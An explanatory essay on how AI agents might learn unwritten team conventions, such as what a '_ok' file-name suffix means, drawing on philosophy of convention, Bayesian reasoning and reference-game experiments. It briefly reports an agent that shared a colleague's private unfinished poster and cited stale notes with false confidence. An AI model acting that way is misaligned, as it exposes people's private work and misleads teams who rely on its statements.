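# Unwritten team conventions and AI agents: how an assistant can learn what a file name means

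## What an unwritten team convention is

An unwritten team convention is a shared practice that team members could explain if asked, but that no document states. These conventions give meaning to file names, folders, labels, spreadsheet columns and other things a team keeps. New colleagues learn them in their first weeks, mostly by watching and asking. Companies now also give work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to open files, run commands and send messages over many steps. An agent may be unable to work out what a team means by its file names, even after reading every file in a shared folder.

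In an invented example, a small consultancy keeps its client reports in a shared folder, and some of the file names end in "_ok". Everyone on the team knows what "_ok" means. The folder holds two versions of one client's autumn report, harbour_v2_ok and harbour_v3, which someone saved yesterday. An account manager asks the team's agent to send the client the finished report.

The ending could mean at least three things. It may mean that the finance lead has approved the figures. A script may add it when a file passes an automatic format check. Or the author may add it when she thinks the report is done, before it is reviewed.

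An agent can read every word of the files correctly and still make the wrong decision because it misunderstands the ending "_ok". If the ending means that the finance lead has approved the file, harbour_v2_ok is the one to send. An agent that thinks the ending marks a format check will probably prefer the newer version and send the client figures that nobody has approved. If a script adds the ending after a format check, an agent that assumes approval will send a file with perfect headings and, perhaps, placeholder numbers in the revenue table, though it might notice those if it opened the file. Errors are harder to notice when authors add the ending themselves, because the report looks complete and only the review that hasn't happened yet would have caught them. An agent that mistakes a real approval for one author's opinion, however, may hold the report back past the client's deadline.

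*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes a close real parallel. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the more than 20 teams at a large technology company that used an agent in their chats, documents and bug trackers. One interviewee had left an unfinished poster in the team folder, and when a colleague asked how it was going, the agent posted the link. The owner considered a poster in that folder private until they said otherwise, but the agent treated it as a file that answered the question. Interviews like these show that such failures happen, but not how often.

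A convention is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group follow because they expect the others to follow it, where another pattern would have worked as well. The invented consultancy could have used "_done" or a green label, so long as everyone used the same one. An artefact is anything a team makes and keeps, such as a file, a table or a piece of code. A trace is a record that people leave when they use an artefact, such as an edit, a message or an entry in the version history. So harbour_v2_ok is an artefact, and the log entry that shows who renamed it is a trace. The convention is what the members expect of one another, and an outsider sees only its effects.

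### Four cases behind the word "tacit"

People often call this sort of knowledge tacit. The word goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, who began his book *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example, which the philosophical paper *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes, is that we can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually can't say how. Polanyi (1962) had made the same point a few years earlier in *Tacit Knowing*, using the example of riding a bicycle.

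"_ok" is different, because anyone at the consultancy could explain it in one sentence. Yet people use the word "tacit" for both. For example, *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists "inaccessible tacit knowledge" among six challenges for people who build software engineering agents. That phrase could cover either a rule someone forgot to write down or a skill nobody can describe. The difference matters a good deal for an agent because the remedy differs, so it helps to separate four cases.

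A convention is easiest for an agent to learn when someone has written it down correctly. For example, someone might leave a note in the folder explaining that "_ok" means finance has approved the file, and the team does use it that way. The agent then only has to find the note and connect it with the task.

A convention may also be written down but out of date. For example, the note still mentions finance, but a script has added the ending since the spring. This is arguably worse than no note, because an agent that has found an answer has little reason to keep looking. The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied treated every file in a shared repository as equally current and authoritative. It cited stale or speculative notes in live discussions, "overconfidently talking about it like it's the law of the land", as one participant put it. It also mistook differences between successive versions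 of a document for contradictions. One morning, a group of developers found a pile of comments asking them to fix nonexistent errors.

A rule can also fail when it is current and clearly stated but hardly anyone follows it. Mark, Fuchs and Sohlenkamp (1997), in *Supporting Groupware Conventions through Contextual Awareness*, followed 12 users of a shared electronic workspace in a German federal ministry. The software prompted them to give each document a file code, which the archive depended on. All but one ignored the rule. The typists entered "0000", and another user admitted to typing a "fantasy number" when they didn't know the real one. An agent that had read the rule and trusted the codes would have filed documents under meaningless codes. The file code was never really a convention in the sense defined above, because there was no regularity for anyone to rely on.

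Other unwritten conventions, such as "_ok", are easy to state. The sociologist Harry Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational tacit knowledge consists of things people could describe if someone made the effort. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins calls it knowledge that is "tacit for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, but more often one person doesn't realise what the other needs to know and so doesn't mention it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". The account manager in the invented example leaves "_ok" unexplained because she has stopped noticing that it needs explaining.

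For example, the ministry's staff all treated some areas of the electronic workspace as private, and a person standing in for an absent colleague would not search them. Mark and colleagues found that nobody had ever discussed this practice, but when they asked where it came from, people readily said it was the same as not going through someone's desk.

The remaining knowledge is hard for anyone to state. Collins divides it into somatic knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, and collective knowledge, which is more relevant to shared folders. Collective knowledge belongs to a society or group, as the rules of a language do, and people acquire it by living in the group. Collins gives the example of a master baker. He argues that machines can take over much of the baking, but not the judgement of how much variation in the finished loaf is acceptable. A finance lead's sense that a report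 is ready for a client is probably similar. She could list some of what she checks but would leave things out.

It is easy to explain that "_ok" in a file name means the finance lead has approved the file, but hard to explain the standard the lead uses to approve it. An agent that only has to send the right file needs just the meaning, while one that has to approve files also needs the standard, which a one-line note can't convey.

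A machine may be able to learn things that people find hard to state. Language models now produce well-formed language, Collins's own standard example, although nobody gave them a complete set of rules. But they learned it from enormous quantities of text, and a team of eight with forty reports produces far less.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, examined why Western laboratories took some 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. A Glasgow group succeeded in 1999, after an exchange of visits with the Moscow team. Collins lists "unrecognized knowledge" among the things that pass between scientists on such visits. One person does something in a certain way without realising that it matters, and the visitor picks up the habit. In his earlier work on lasers, for example, builders had copied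 designs with a short electrical lead without knowing that its inductance was important. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* makes the fair objection that if nobody knew about the lead, it's unclear in what sense anyone had knowledge of it, tacit or otherwise.

Teams surely have habits of this sort, whatever the right label. Perhaps the report writers at the invented consultancy always export their figures after the overnight data update, and nobody has noticed that the reports would be wrong if they didn't. An agent wouldn't learn this by asking, but it might find the pattern in the timestamps. By contrast, a colleague can immediately explain what "_ok" means, while the files may not make it clear.

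An agent that meets a puzzling file name can't easily tell which of these situations it is in. Collins observes that people have the same difficulty. Until someone makes relational knowledge explicit, it seems like the deeper kinds to a person who lacks it, and that person learns it through contact with someone who has it.

### Where an agent's knowledge of a workplace comes from

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a language model using tools in a loop. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses "context" to mean the set of tokens, or small pieces of text, that the model processes to produce its next output. Anything an agent knows about the consultancy must therefore be in that context, which comes from several sources, or in the model's parameters, the numbers set by training.

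The request "Send the finished report" doesn't include a file name, and understanding "finished" depends on a convention the agent doesn't know. Anthropic warns developers that the standing instructions they write for agents can be too vague or can falsely assume shared context. A hurried colleague's one-line message is likely to be worse.

Many agents also read an instruction file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session with a fresh context, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, so anything it needs to know at the start must come from outside the conversation. Anthropic's training material recommends including what a new joiner would need, even if people previously kept that knowledge in their heads. Its sample file, for an insurer's customer portal, tells the agent not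 to change the versions of outside software packages because the platform team owns them. A similar line would settle what "_ok" means. The training material also recommends adding a correction to the file when Claude makes the same mistake twice. Waiting for a second mistake is risky when the convention covers what may go to clients.

Most of what an agent learns about a workplace probably comes from material it opens with tools. It can keep a list of file paths and use names, folder structure and timestamps to choose which files to open, rather than loading a whole folder. Anthropic's example is a file called test_utils.py, which suggests one purpose inside a folder of tests and another beside a program's core logic. An agent can make that inference because many software projects use those names the same way. The invented agent could also check who renamed harbour_v2_ok or read messages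 that mention it, and would then be working from traces.

Memory consists of notes that an agent system saves in one session and reads in later ones. Claude Code writes such notes from its users' corrections and preferences, so they would include the meaning of "_ok" only if it had already come up. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge among an organisation's AI agents, describes AI memory as capturing the partly externalised traces of experience that surface while people work with an AI system. It distinguishes these traces from the full tacit dimension that Polanyi had in mind.

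Finally, the agent can ask someone. The account manager could answer in ten seconds, but whether the agent can use the answer later depends on the system. In the deployment that Qadri and colleagues studied, the developers kept one-on-one conversations out of the agent's context for group chats, for good privacy reasons. If someone had explained "_ok" in a private message, that agent could not have used the explanation when the question came up in the team's channel. In a long task, the conversation can also outgrow the space available. Some systems then replace it with a summary, and Anthropic notes that an overly aggressive summary can lose details that turn out to matter later.

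The remaining possible source is training, which gives a model most of what it knows about the world but can't give it the meaning of "_ok". The consultancy's folder was not in the training text. Even if it had been, or if the company had trained a model further on its own files and messages, the model would have absorbed the artefacts and traces but no statement of that meaning, because nobody ever wrote one.

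A different convention would have worked as well, so facts about teams in general don't determine which one this team adopted. Suppose a second consultancy has the same two files and the same request, but there "_ok" comes from the format check rather than the finance lead. A model given only the request and the file names has the same information in both offices, so if it settles on one meaning, it will be wrong in one of them. More training on data from other offices won't help. A more capable model may do better by searching the version history or recognising that it should ask, but either way it gets the answer from the workplace.

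Training lets a model guess at a convention from what most teams do. "Ok" usually signals agreement, so approval is a sensible first reading. Such guesses will often be right, especially about habits that people bring from elsewhere. A model that knew only about offices in general might well have guessed that the ministry's staff wouldn't search each other's private folders. It would have had more trouble guessing how they filed documents, because two groups sharing a workspace used different systems, both ordinary. The typists arranged documents by owner and date, while the officials who wrote them preferred to sort by task and subject.

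## Why records alone may not settle what a file name means

An agent that can't work out what "_ok" means from general knowledge of offices can often find the answer in the team's records. But even a long and accurate set of records can fit several meanings equally well, a situation philosophers of science call underdetermination. When that happens, more records of the same kind won't help, and the agent needs a different kind of record or a person to ask.

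### Two equally good outcomes

The philosopher David Lewis explained why this happens in *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophical paper, describes his account as arguably still the received view. Lewis treated conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which people can fit their actions together in several ways and care mainly that they do fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and don't mind which of two restaurants they go to.

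The invented consultancy has the same problem when it needs a mark for approved reports. The finance lead chooses which ending to put on their file names, and the account manager chooses which ending to look for. In each cell below, the first number is the lead's payoff and the second is the manager's.

| | Manager looks for "_ok" | Manager looks for "_done" |
|---|---|---|
| Lead marks approved files "_ok" | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
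| Lead marks approved files "_done" | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, which means that neither person can do better by changing only their own choice. Someone could know everything in this table and still not know which outcome the team had settled on. Even if an agent is quite certain that the team wants only approved reports to reach clients, the team could meet that goal equally well by using "_done" to mark approval and "_ok" to mark something else, such as a format check.

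Under Lewis's full definition, a regularity is a convention in a group if everyone follows it in some recurring situation, everyone expects the others to follow it, and everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Each member must also want everyone to follow it if at least all but one already do. They must have the same conditional preference for some alternative regularity that nobody could follow at the same time as the first. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later allowed occasional exceptions. Only the first condition, that people follow the regularity, is about behaviour that a folder could record directly. The rest concern what people expect, want and know about one another.

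A group usually settles on one outcome rather than another by following precedent. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, the economist Paul David (1994) quotes Lewis's remark that it doesn't matter why people coordinated the first time, and that even luck is enough. Perhaps an analyst at the consultancy first typed "_ok" because it was short, and the others copied her.

The choice of label isn't always pure luck, though. David also recounts Thomas Schelling's observation that people who can't communicate look for an option that stands out. "_ok" stands out as a mark of approval in a way that "_q7" doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers, including Cailin O'Connor, accordingly treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. An outsider's guess about a label is safer when the group was likely to arrive at that label anyway. But "ok" is also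 a natural label for a file that has passed a format check, so the guess could still be wrong.

Margaret Gilbert argues, against Lewis, that a convention can survive even if few people observe it, as when a social circle still thinks one ought to send a thank-you note after dinner but hardly anyone does. Suppose everyone at the consultancy agrees that "_ok" should mean approval, but busy authors add it before a report is approved. An agent that studied behaviour would learn that authors add it early, and one that asked a manager would probably learn the rule. The agent needs to know both to send the right report. *Convention for One* argues that individuals very often develop conventions with their future selves, so one author's "_ok" may be a private reminder in a folder where everyone else uses it to mean approval.

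### Twenty files and one correction

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how much a given record helps. The agent starts with a probability for each reading of "_ok". It multiplies that by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the reading is correct, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

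P(reading | evidence) = P(evidence | reading) × P(reading) / P(evidence)

Suppose the agent initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to "the finance lead has approved the figures", 0.3 to "a script has checked the format" and 0.2 to "the author thinks it is finished". The office and these numbers are invented.

The agent looks up the last twenty reports that the consultancy sent to clients. All twenty end in "_ok". This doesn't favour approval over the other readings, because the consultancy sends a report only after the author has finished it, the script has checked it and the lead has approved it. Whichever of these steps adds the ending, every sent report will have it. The probability that all twenty files end in "_ok" is therefore 1 under each reading, so seeing them, or even two hundred like them, should not change how likely the agent thinks each reading is.

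The agent then finds in the version history that the lead opened a report whose file name already ended in "_ok" and heavily corrected the revenue section. If the ending meant she had approved the report, she would have been overturning her own decision, which should be rare, so the likelihood of these corrections is 0.05. If a script or the author adds the ending, her review comes afterwards and heavy corrections are common, so the likelihood is 0.5.

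| What "_ok" means | At the start | After twenty sent files | Likelihood of the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead has approved | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Script has checked format | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Author thinks it is finished | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The products are 0.025, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 0.275, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. After twenty files that left the probabilities unchanged, one edit made the most probable reading the least probable. A trace helps an agent choose between readings only if the readings disagree about it, and an agent can have any number of traces on which they all agree.

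The correction doesn't help distinguish the script from the author, because it was equally likely under both readings. Their ratio is still three to two. The log of who renamed the file would distinguish them. Suppose it shows that the author renamed the file herself. The likelihood of that entry is 0.1 if the name means approval (the lead may have asked her to rename it), 0.02 if it came from the script, and 0.95 if it reflects the author's own judgement. The probabilities of the three readings then become roughly 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95.

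So an agent with limited time should look for cases where only some of the three steps happened. Sent reports are about the worst place to look, since sending requires all three. Abandoned drafts are better, as are reports the lead returned and files renamed at three in the morning.

The calculation could still go wrong in two ways. First, the likelihood of 0.05 is a guess about how this lead works. If she often reopens reports after approving them, it might be 0.25, and then the probability that "_ok" means approved falls only to a third. Interpreting evidence of one unwritten convention may therefore require knowing another. Second, the calculation assumes that the true meaning is on the list. If "_ok" marks reports that a lawyer has cleared, the agent can keep updating and only become more confident in a wrong answer.

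### Rules that fit the same examples

Philosophers have a more radical version of this worry. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. He continues it correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. The examples he learned from fit a rule of adding two up to 1,000 and four after that.

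Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defines a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Everything she has calculated fits both plus and quus. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant plus all along, so that 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 and 5 is wrong. She can't appeal to the instructions she gave herself, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words in them. Her disposition to answer 125 isn't enough either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Kripke finds in Wittgenstein the answer that nothing about a person considered alone settles what she meant, and that talk of right and wrong answers makes sense within a community whose members check one another.

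Offices often produce rules like quus, contrived as it looks. For example, a file name might mean "approved" until 31 March and "format-checked" after that, because somebody installed a script without changing the file names. Every record from before April fits both this rule and the simpler rule that the name always means "approved". An agent can deal with this by giving more weight to recent records and checking whether the process has changed.

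Kripke's sceptical conclusion doesn't apply to the consultancy's agent. His sceptic doubts that there is any fact about what a speaker means, even for someone who knows her whole history and everything in her mind. The agent has a much easier problem, because the account manager knows what "_ok" means and can explain it. A sceptic could reinterpret her explanation, but he could do the same to any English sentence, and people still communicate in English.

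The problem does arise in one situation, when a case is new to everyone on the team. Suppose the lead approves a report and the author then corrects a spelling mistake. The team may never have considered whether the file keeps its "_ok", or whether a Spanish translation of an approved report gets one. If so, the answer isn't in the records or in anyone's head. Searching further won't help, because there is no answer until the agent asks and someone decides.

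### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) make a similar point about language models and text in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Formally, this relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. They claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, however much form it is trained on.

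Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways on separate islands. It has never seen either island, but it becomes very good at predicting how one castaway replies to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It handles small talk well, and when the remaining castaway describes how to build a coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when she faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help, because it has no idea what sticks are. Another example is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, that is then asked what a program does when it runs.

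Bender and Koller's examples of things outside language include bank accounts and computer file systems. The ending "_ok" refers to an event in the office, such as the lead's decision to approve. A list of a million file names wouldn't connect the ending with that event. Their argument may be stronger for a team's labels than for English, where words appear alongside other words in billions of sentences.

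A folder with a version history contains more than form. Bender and Koller discuss the objection that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should produce for a given input. They accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, and they call this partial grounding. Edit logs similarly connect the ending "_ok" with what people did just before and after adding it. Use therefore leaves evidence, as critics of the argument would expect, and this reply seems partly right for a team's files. It fails when different conventions lead to the same behaviour, or when the behaviour leaves no trace, for example because the lead approves reports with a nod.

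The paper also cites research showing that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, whereas children do learn from exchanges in which they and an adult are attending to the same thing. An agent reading old logs is in some ways like the children watching television, although it already knows a language. A new colleague, by contrast, can point at a file and ask about it.

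The argument is a poor forecast of what agents can do, because it is about systems trained on form alone, and few people now deploy those. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears. That doesn't refute the argument, because developers also train them on images, human ratings and the results of running code.

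Another reply questions the definition of meaning. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives justice or a prime number directly, but text is a good source for the relations that give such words their meaning.

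In the consultancy, this would explain where the agent's starting probabilities come from. A model that has learned how "approve", "draft", "review" and "client" relate to one another has also learned that approval normally comes before sending and that file endings often mark a stage of work. The agent will therefore seriously consider only three readings of "_ok" and ignore implausible ones, such as that it marks files saved on a Tuesday. This helps a great deal, but "_ok" could still mean either approval or a format check, since both come between drafting and sending.

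In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having had any contact with it because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports the suggestion that language models may inherit reference in much the same way. An agent could inherit the meanings of "report" and "approve" from English speakers, but only a few people in one office use "_ok", and the agent has only just joined them.

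If the reply is right, an agent that names files as well as reading them can use a team's label with the team's meaning before it knows what that meaning is. Suppose the agent has seen "_ok" on finished files and starts adding it to its own. Colleagues will take the ending to mean that the lead has approved the figures, whatever the agent meant by it.

Ellie Pavlick, whose reply the same work describes, regards the question as empirical and would settle it by studying what models represent internally. In a 2022 survey of people working on language processing, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Understanding of a file ending is easier to test in practice, by checking whether the agent sends the approved report.

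### When a few observations are enough

Records can settle a convention quickly in the right circumstances. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) studied simulated players that had to join a group with established conventions. Such players usually train by self-play, practising with one another and adjusting their behaviour to earn more reward. But they may settle on a convention that works among themselves and fails with everyone else.

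In one game, ten players moved around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another player. Over 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and a player moved from one kind of group to the other did badly. The researchers then gave a learner a few records of what members of its future group had done in particular situations, and added a term to the training objective that favoured matching those records. With this combined training, twenty observations, two for each player, were enough to guide the learner to the correct side of the road, though they weren't enough for it to learn to drive by imitation alone.

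The consultancy's agent learned nothing from twenty sent reports, so the number of examples can't be what makes observation work. By contrast, nearly any sample of driving will show whether people keep left or right, because the two look different almost everywhere on a road. Lerer and Peysakhovich also assumed that the group was already playing an equilibrium, in which everybody responds well to everybody else. A huge number of ways to behave might fit the observations, but only a few of them are equilibria.

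A second game was closer to the problem of file names. A speaker knew which of three coloured landmarks was the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go there. With a different symbol for each landmark, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages. Agents from separately trained pairs couldn't communicate with each other. A speaker could learn the group's language by imitation alone, because it only had to match goals with symbols. Listeners that learned only by imitation did badly, and with fewer than 1,024 observations their scores were too low to appear on the chart. Listeners that also practised did well with relatively few observations. An agent that has to act on "_ok" is a listener, and will meet situations that the records don't cover.

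Observations also helped players learn a convention that they never found through practice alone. In a version of the stag hunt, a player earned 1 point for picking a plant, while two players who reached a stag together earned 5 each. Pairs trained by ordinary self-play always ended up picking plants, because hunting isn't worthwhile while the partner is still bad at it. Players that had seen records of hunters often learned to hunt. Teams also have arrangements that work well but that a newcomer wouldn't invent.

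It's less clear how far these results apply to an office. The traffic players trained for 800,000 episodes, far more trial and error than a consultancy would allow an agent that sends reports. A language model's general knowledge of how offices work might replace some of that training by ruling out unworkable conventions, but the experiments didn't test that. The assumption of a stable equilibrium can also be false, as it was for the file codes at the German ministry.

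### Why firms keep private codes

In *The Limits of Organization* (1974), the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic explanation of why firms put up with labels like "_ok" that outsiders find hard to understand. An organisation takes in far more information than any one person could, most of it irrelevant, so its members need a compressed way to pass on the part that matters, which Arrow called a code. As David quotes him, learning a code is "an act of irreversible investment", and once everyone has learned it, the code is hard to change. It reflects what people expected when the firm began, so firms that began at different times will have different codes even if they compete in the same market.

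A code also affects what gets recorded. Warglien points out in *Language and economic organization* that a code can keep out information that becomes relevant later. If the consultancy has an ending for approved reports but none for reports approved subject to one last question from the client, people will probably use "_ok" for both, and no search of the file names will recover the difference.

Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, turned Arrow's idea into a model. A salesman meets clients with various problems and describes each one to an engineer. Because people's memories are limited, they can share only K words, so each word has to cover a group of problems. The engineer then searches within the group, which costs more the larger it is. If word k covers n_k problems and comes up with probability p_k, the expected cost of the code is

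D = Σ p_k × d(n_k)

where d(n) is the cost of searching among n problems. The best code has precise words for common problems and vague ones for rare problems. A team that deals with approved reports all day will want a short, exact label for them.

Sharing a code between teams can make file names harder to interpret, as an invented example shows. Suppose each file in an office is approved, waiting for figures or waiting for the client, but only two file-name endings are available. Searching among n possible meanings takes n units of effort. In the reports team, 80% of files are approved and 10% are in each of the other two states. Its best code gives approved files their own ending and uses the other ending for everything else, so the expected effort is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. In the design team, 80% of files are waiting for the client and 10% are in each of the other states, so giving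 the client state its own ending also results in an expected effort of 1.2. If the teams are the same size and must share one code, the average frequencies are 45% approved, 10% waiting for figures and 45% waiting for the client. Only one of the two common states can have its own ending, so the expected effort rises to 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.55.

A shared code may be worth this if it lets the teams help each other with clients. When each unit of searching costs a tenth of what a client is worth, cooperation has to bring in only about 4% more clients to pay for itself, but this rises to about 37% when searching costs four tenths. In the model, the teams can also keep separate codes and employ a manager to translate between them, which is best when imprecision is moderately expensive.

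In the model, everyone is better off with one common vocabulary than with a compromise in which an engineer learns separate words for two salesmen, because both sets of words take up the same limited memory. Crémer and colleagues admit that this result is too strong, and that in reality an engineer would probably learn more words than a salesman. They also assume that an organisation chooses its code, but nobody may ever have chosen "_ok". Warglien describes a model by Birger Wernerfelt that drops this assumption and finds that several codes can be stable, including some inefficient ones. So a team's private code is probably useful to the team, but it may not be the best one available.

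Microsoft's experience in the 1990s illustrates the trade-off between local and common categories. Its business units had their own financial categories and eighteen personnel databases, all of which classified the data differently. The manager for Germany defended his unit's system because it captured the nuances of the German business. But when headquarters asked managers how many people they employed, the chief operating officer described their answers as "to put it charitably, poetic". After the company introduced common categories, managers could make sense of each other's figures.

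AI agents change parts of this trade-off. They search quickly, and in the model easier searching favours broad, shared codes. The whole model depends on a limit to how many words one can learn, which is hardly an agent's main difficulty. An agent could remember the private codes of every team in a company, and would translate well between teams if somebody told it what the codes meant.

An agent that serves several teams has to watch for words that those teams use differently. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed everyone on board. Investigators found no individual guilty. Drawing on a study of the incident, Crémer and colleagues list as one cause that the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and the Army did not. The Army pilots didn't think they were breaking the rules for the no-fly zone, and the Air Force pilots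 didn't expect to meet American helicopters there. The two services also used the abbreviation AOR, for "area of responsibility", with opposite meanings.

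## Experiments on how partners and teams form private meanings

People usually notice that two groups use a word like "aircraft" differently only long after the difference arose. Psychologists can watch private meanings form from the beginning in a repeated reference game. One person, the director, describes pictures so that another, the matcher, can pick them out from a set they both have. The same pictures come up repeatedly, so experimenters can compare the director's first description of a picture with her sixth.

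### From forty-one words to eight

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated eight pairs of Stanford students at tables, with an opaque screen between partners. Both partners had the same twelve cards. Each card showed a tangram, a black silhouette that is made from seven simple shapes and may look vaguely like a person or an animal. One partner, the director, had the cards in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. After each round the experimenters pointed out any mistakes and shuffled both sets. Six rounds took about 25 minutes.

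In the first round, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the director called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, with the biggest drop between the first round and the second. Their speaking turns also fell, from 3.7 per figure to about one. The error rate over the whole game was only 2%.

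Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs attribute the saving to what the matcher does. The director offers a description, and the pair moves on only when the matcher has accepted it, either by saying "okay" or by letting the conversation continue. If she is unsure, she can delay moving on. When one director called a figure "the rabbit", the matcher replied with a drawn-out "uh", and he added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. The two then shared the whole description, including what he had added, and either could take all of it for granted the next time. The share of placements that needed only one description and a simple acknowledgement rose from 18% in the first round to 84% in the last.

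The number of cards left to choose from can't explain why descriptions were so much shorter in the sixth round than in the first. As a round goes on, fewer cards are left, so the director needs to say less about each one, and in the first round descriptions did shrink by 4.6 words with each position. But by the sixth round they shrank by only 0.4 words per position, although the number of remaining cards fell just as fast. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that the partners were by then relying on labels they had already agreed on. The test isn't perfect, since a description of eight words has little room to shrink.

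"The ice skater" is a small convention in Lewis's sense, because "the one with two arms" would have worked as well. An outsider could probably still find the right card by looking through the twelve for a skater. But an outsider who opens a report in the invented consultancy's folder can't see in the same way whether anyone approved it, or who did.

In an earlier version of the game, Krauss and Weinheimer found that people shortened their descriptions only if the listener could reply. Someone who names a file usually gets no reply. A person who types "_ok" can't tell when a future reader is unsure what it means, so the convention has to come from conversations elsewhere, and the folder contains only the label.

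### People who only overheard

Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, added an overhearer to the game, who listened to everything the director and matcher said and tried to arrange the same figures. Overhearers did worse than matchers, although both heard the same words.

The likely reason is that the conversation went at the matcher's pace. When a description puzzled her, she could ask about it, and the director kept trying until one made sense to her. If she understood immediately, he went on to the next figure, even if the overhearer was still looking for the last one. A comparison that worked for her might mean nothing to the overhearer, who had no way to say so.

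An agent that reads old messages is in much the same position. Suppose that last spring, in the invented consultancy, the finance lead wrote to an author "same fix as harbour, then ok it", and the author answered "done". The exchange stopped there because the two understood each other. The agent can't tell from it whether the lead was approving the report or telling the author to mark it as finished. Rereading the thread and opening the files it mentions should help, but the agent can't get the lead to say more in a conversation that is already over.

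In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) studied what a speaker assumes about someone who was nearby during an earlier conversation. A director played six rounds with one matcher and then six more with a second. During the first six rounds, the second matcher was in one of four places. Some sat beside the director as silent members of the group. Others were next door, where they saw the figures and heard the conversation on a video monitor, and the director knew this. A third group sat behind the director, where they could hear everything but not see the figures. The rest were in another room doing something unrelated. Each condition had eight groups of three students.

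| Where the second matcher had been | Seconds, last round with first matcher | Seconds, first round with second matcher | Words per figure, before and after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the director | 44 | 70 | 8.8 → 15.4 |
| Next door, with sound and picture | 55 | 128 | 11.3 → 22.6 |
| In the room, unable to see the figures | 50 | 217 | 9.8 → 45.5 |
| Elsewhere, hearing nothing | 48 | 196 | 8.2 → 30.4 |

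People who had heard every word but seen no figures were no quicker than complete newcomers, and directors used even more words with them. They knew the labels but not which figures the labels referred to. An agent that can read a team's chat but not its files could have the same problem.

The first two rows are harder to explain, because those matchers had access to the same sights and sounds. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that speakers don't normally track what non-participants have learned, and can't be sure those people were paying attention. The students in the video condition also came from a different university, although the four sets of directors were equally fast before the change of partner. The experiment recorded words and time, so it doesn't show how well an overhearer would have done if the director had kept using the old labels.

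The directors were careful with people they hadn't spoken to, but an office may not be as careful with an agent. Colleagues give the long description to someone who is obviously new. If they believe an agent has read the whole channel, they may talk to it as they would to the person who sat beside the director, using labels it has seen but never had explained.

*Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* describes work by Fox Tree, who found that overhearers identified abstract shapes better after listening to two people discuss them than after listening to one person describe them. A follow-up study traced the advantage to hearing more than one perspective on the same shape. If that carries over to written messages, an agent trying to learn what "_ok" means would learn more from a thread in which an author and the lead disagree about whether a report deserves that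 label than from one person's announcement.

### When two groups with different labels merge

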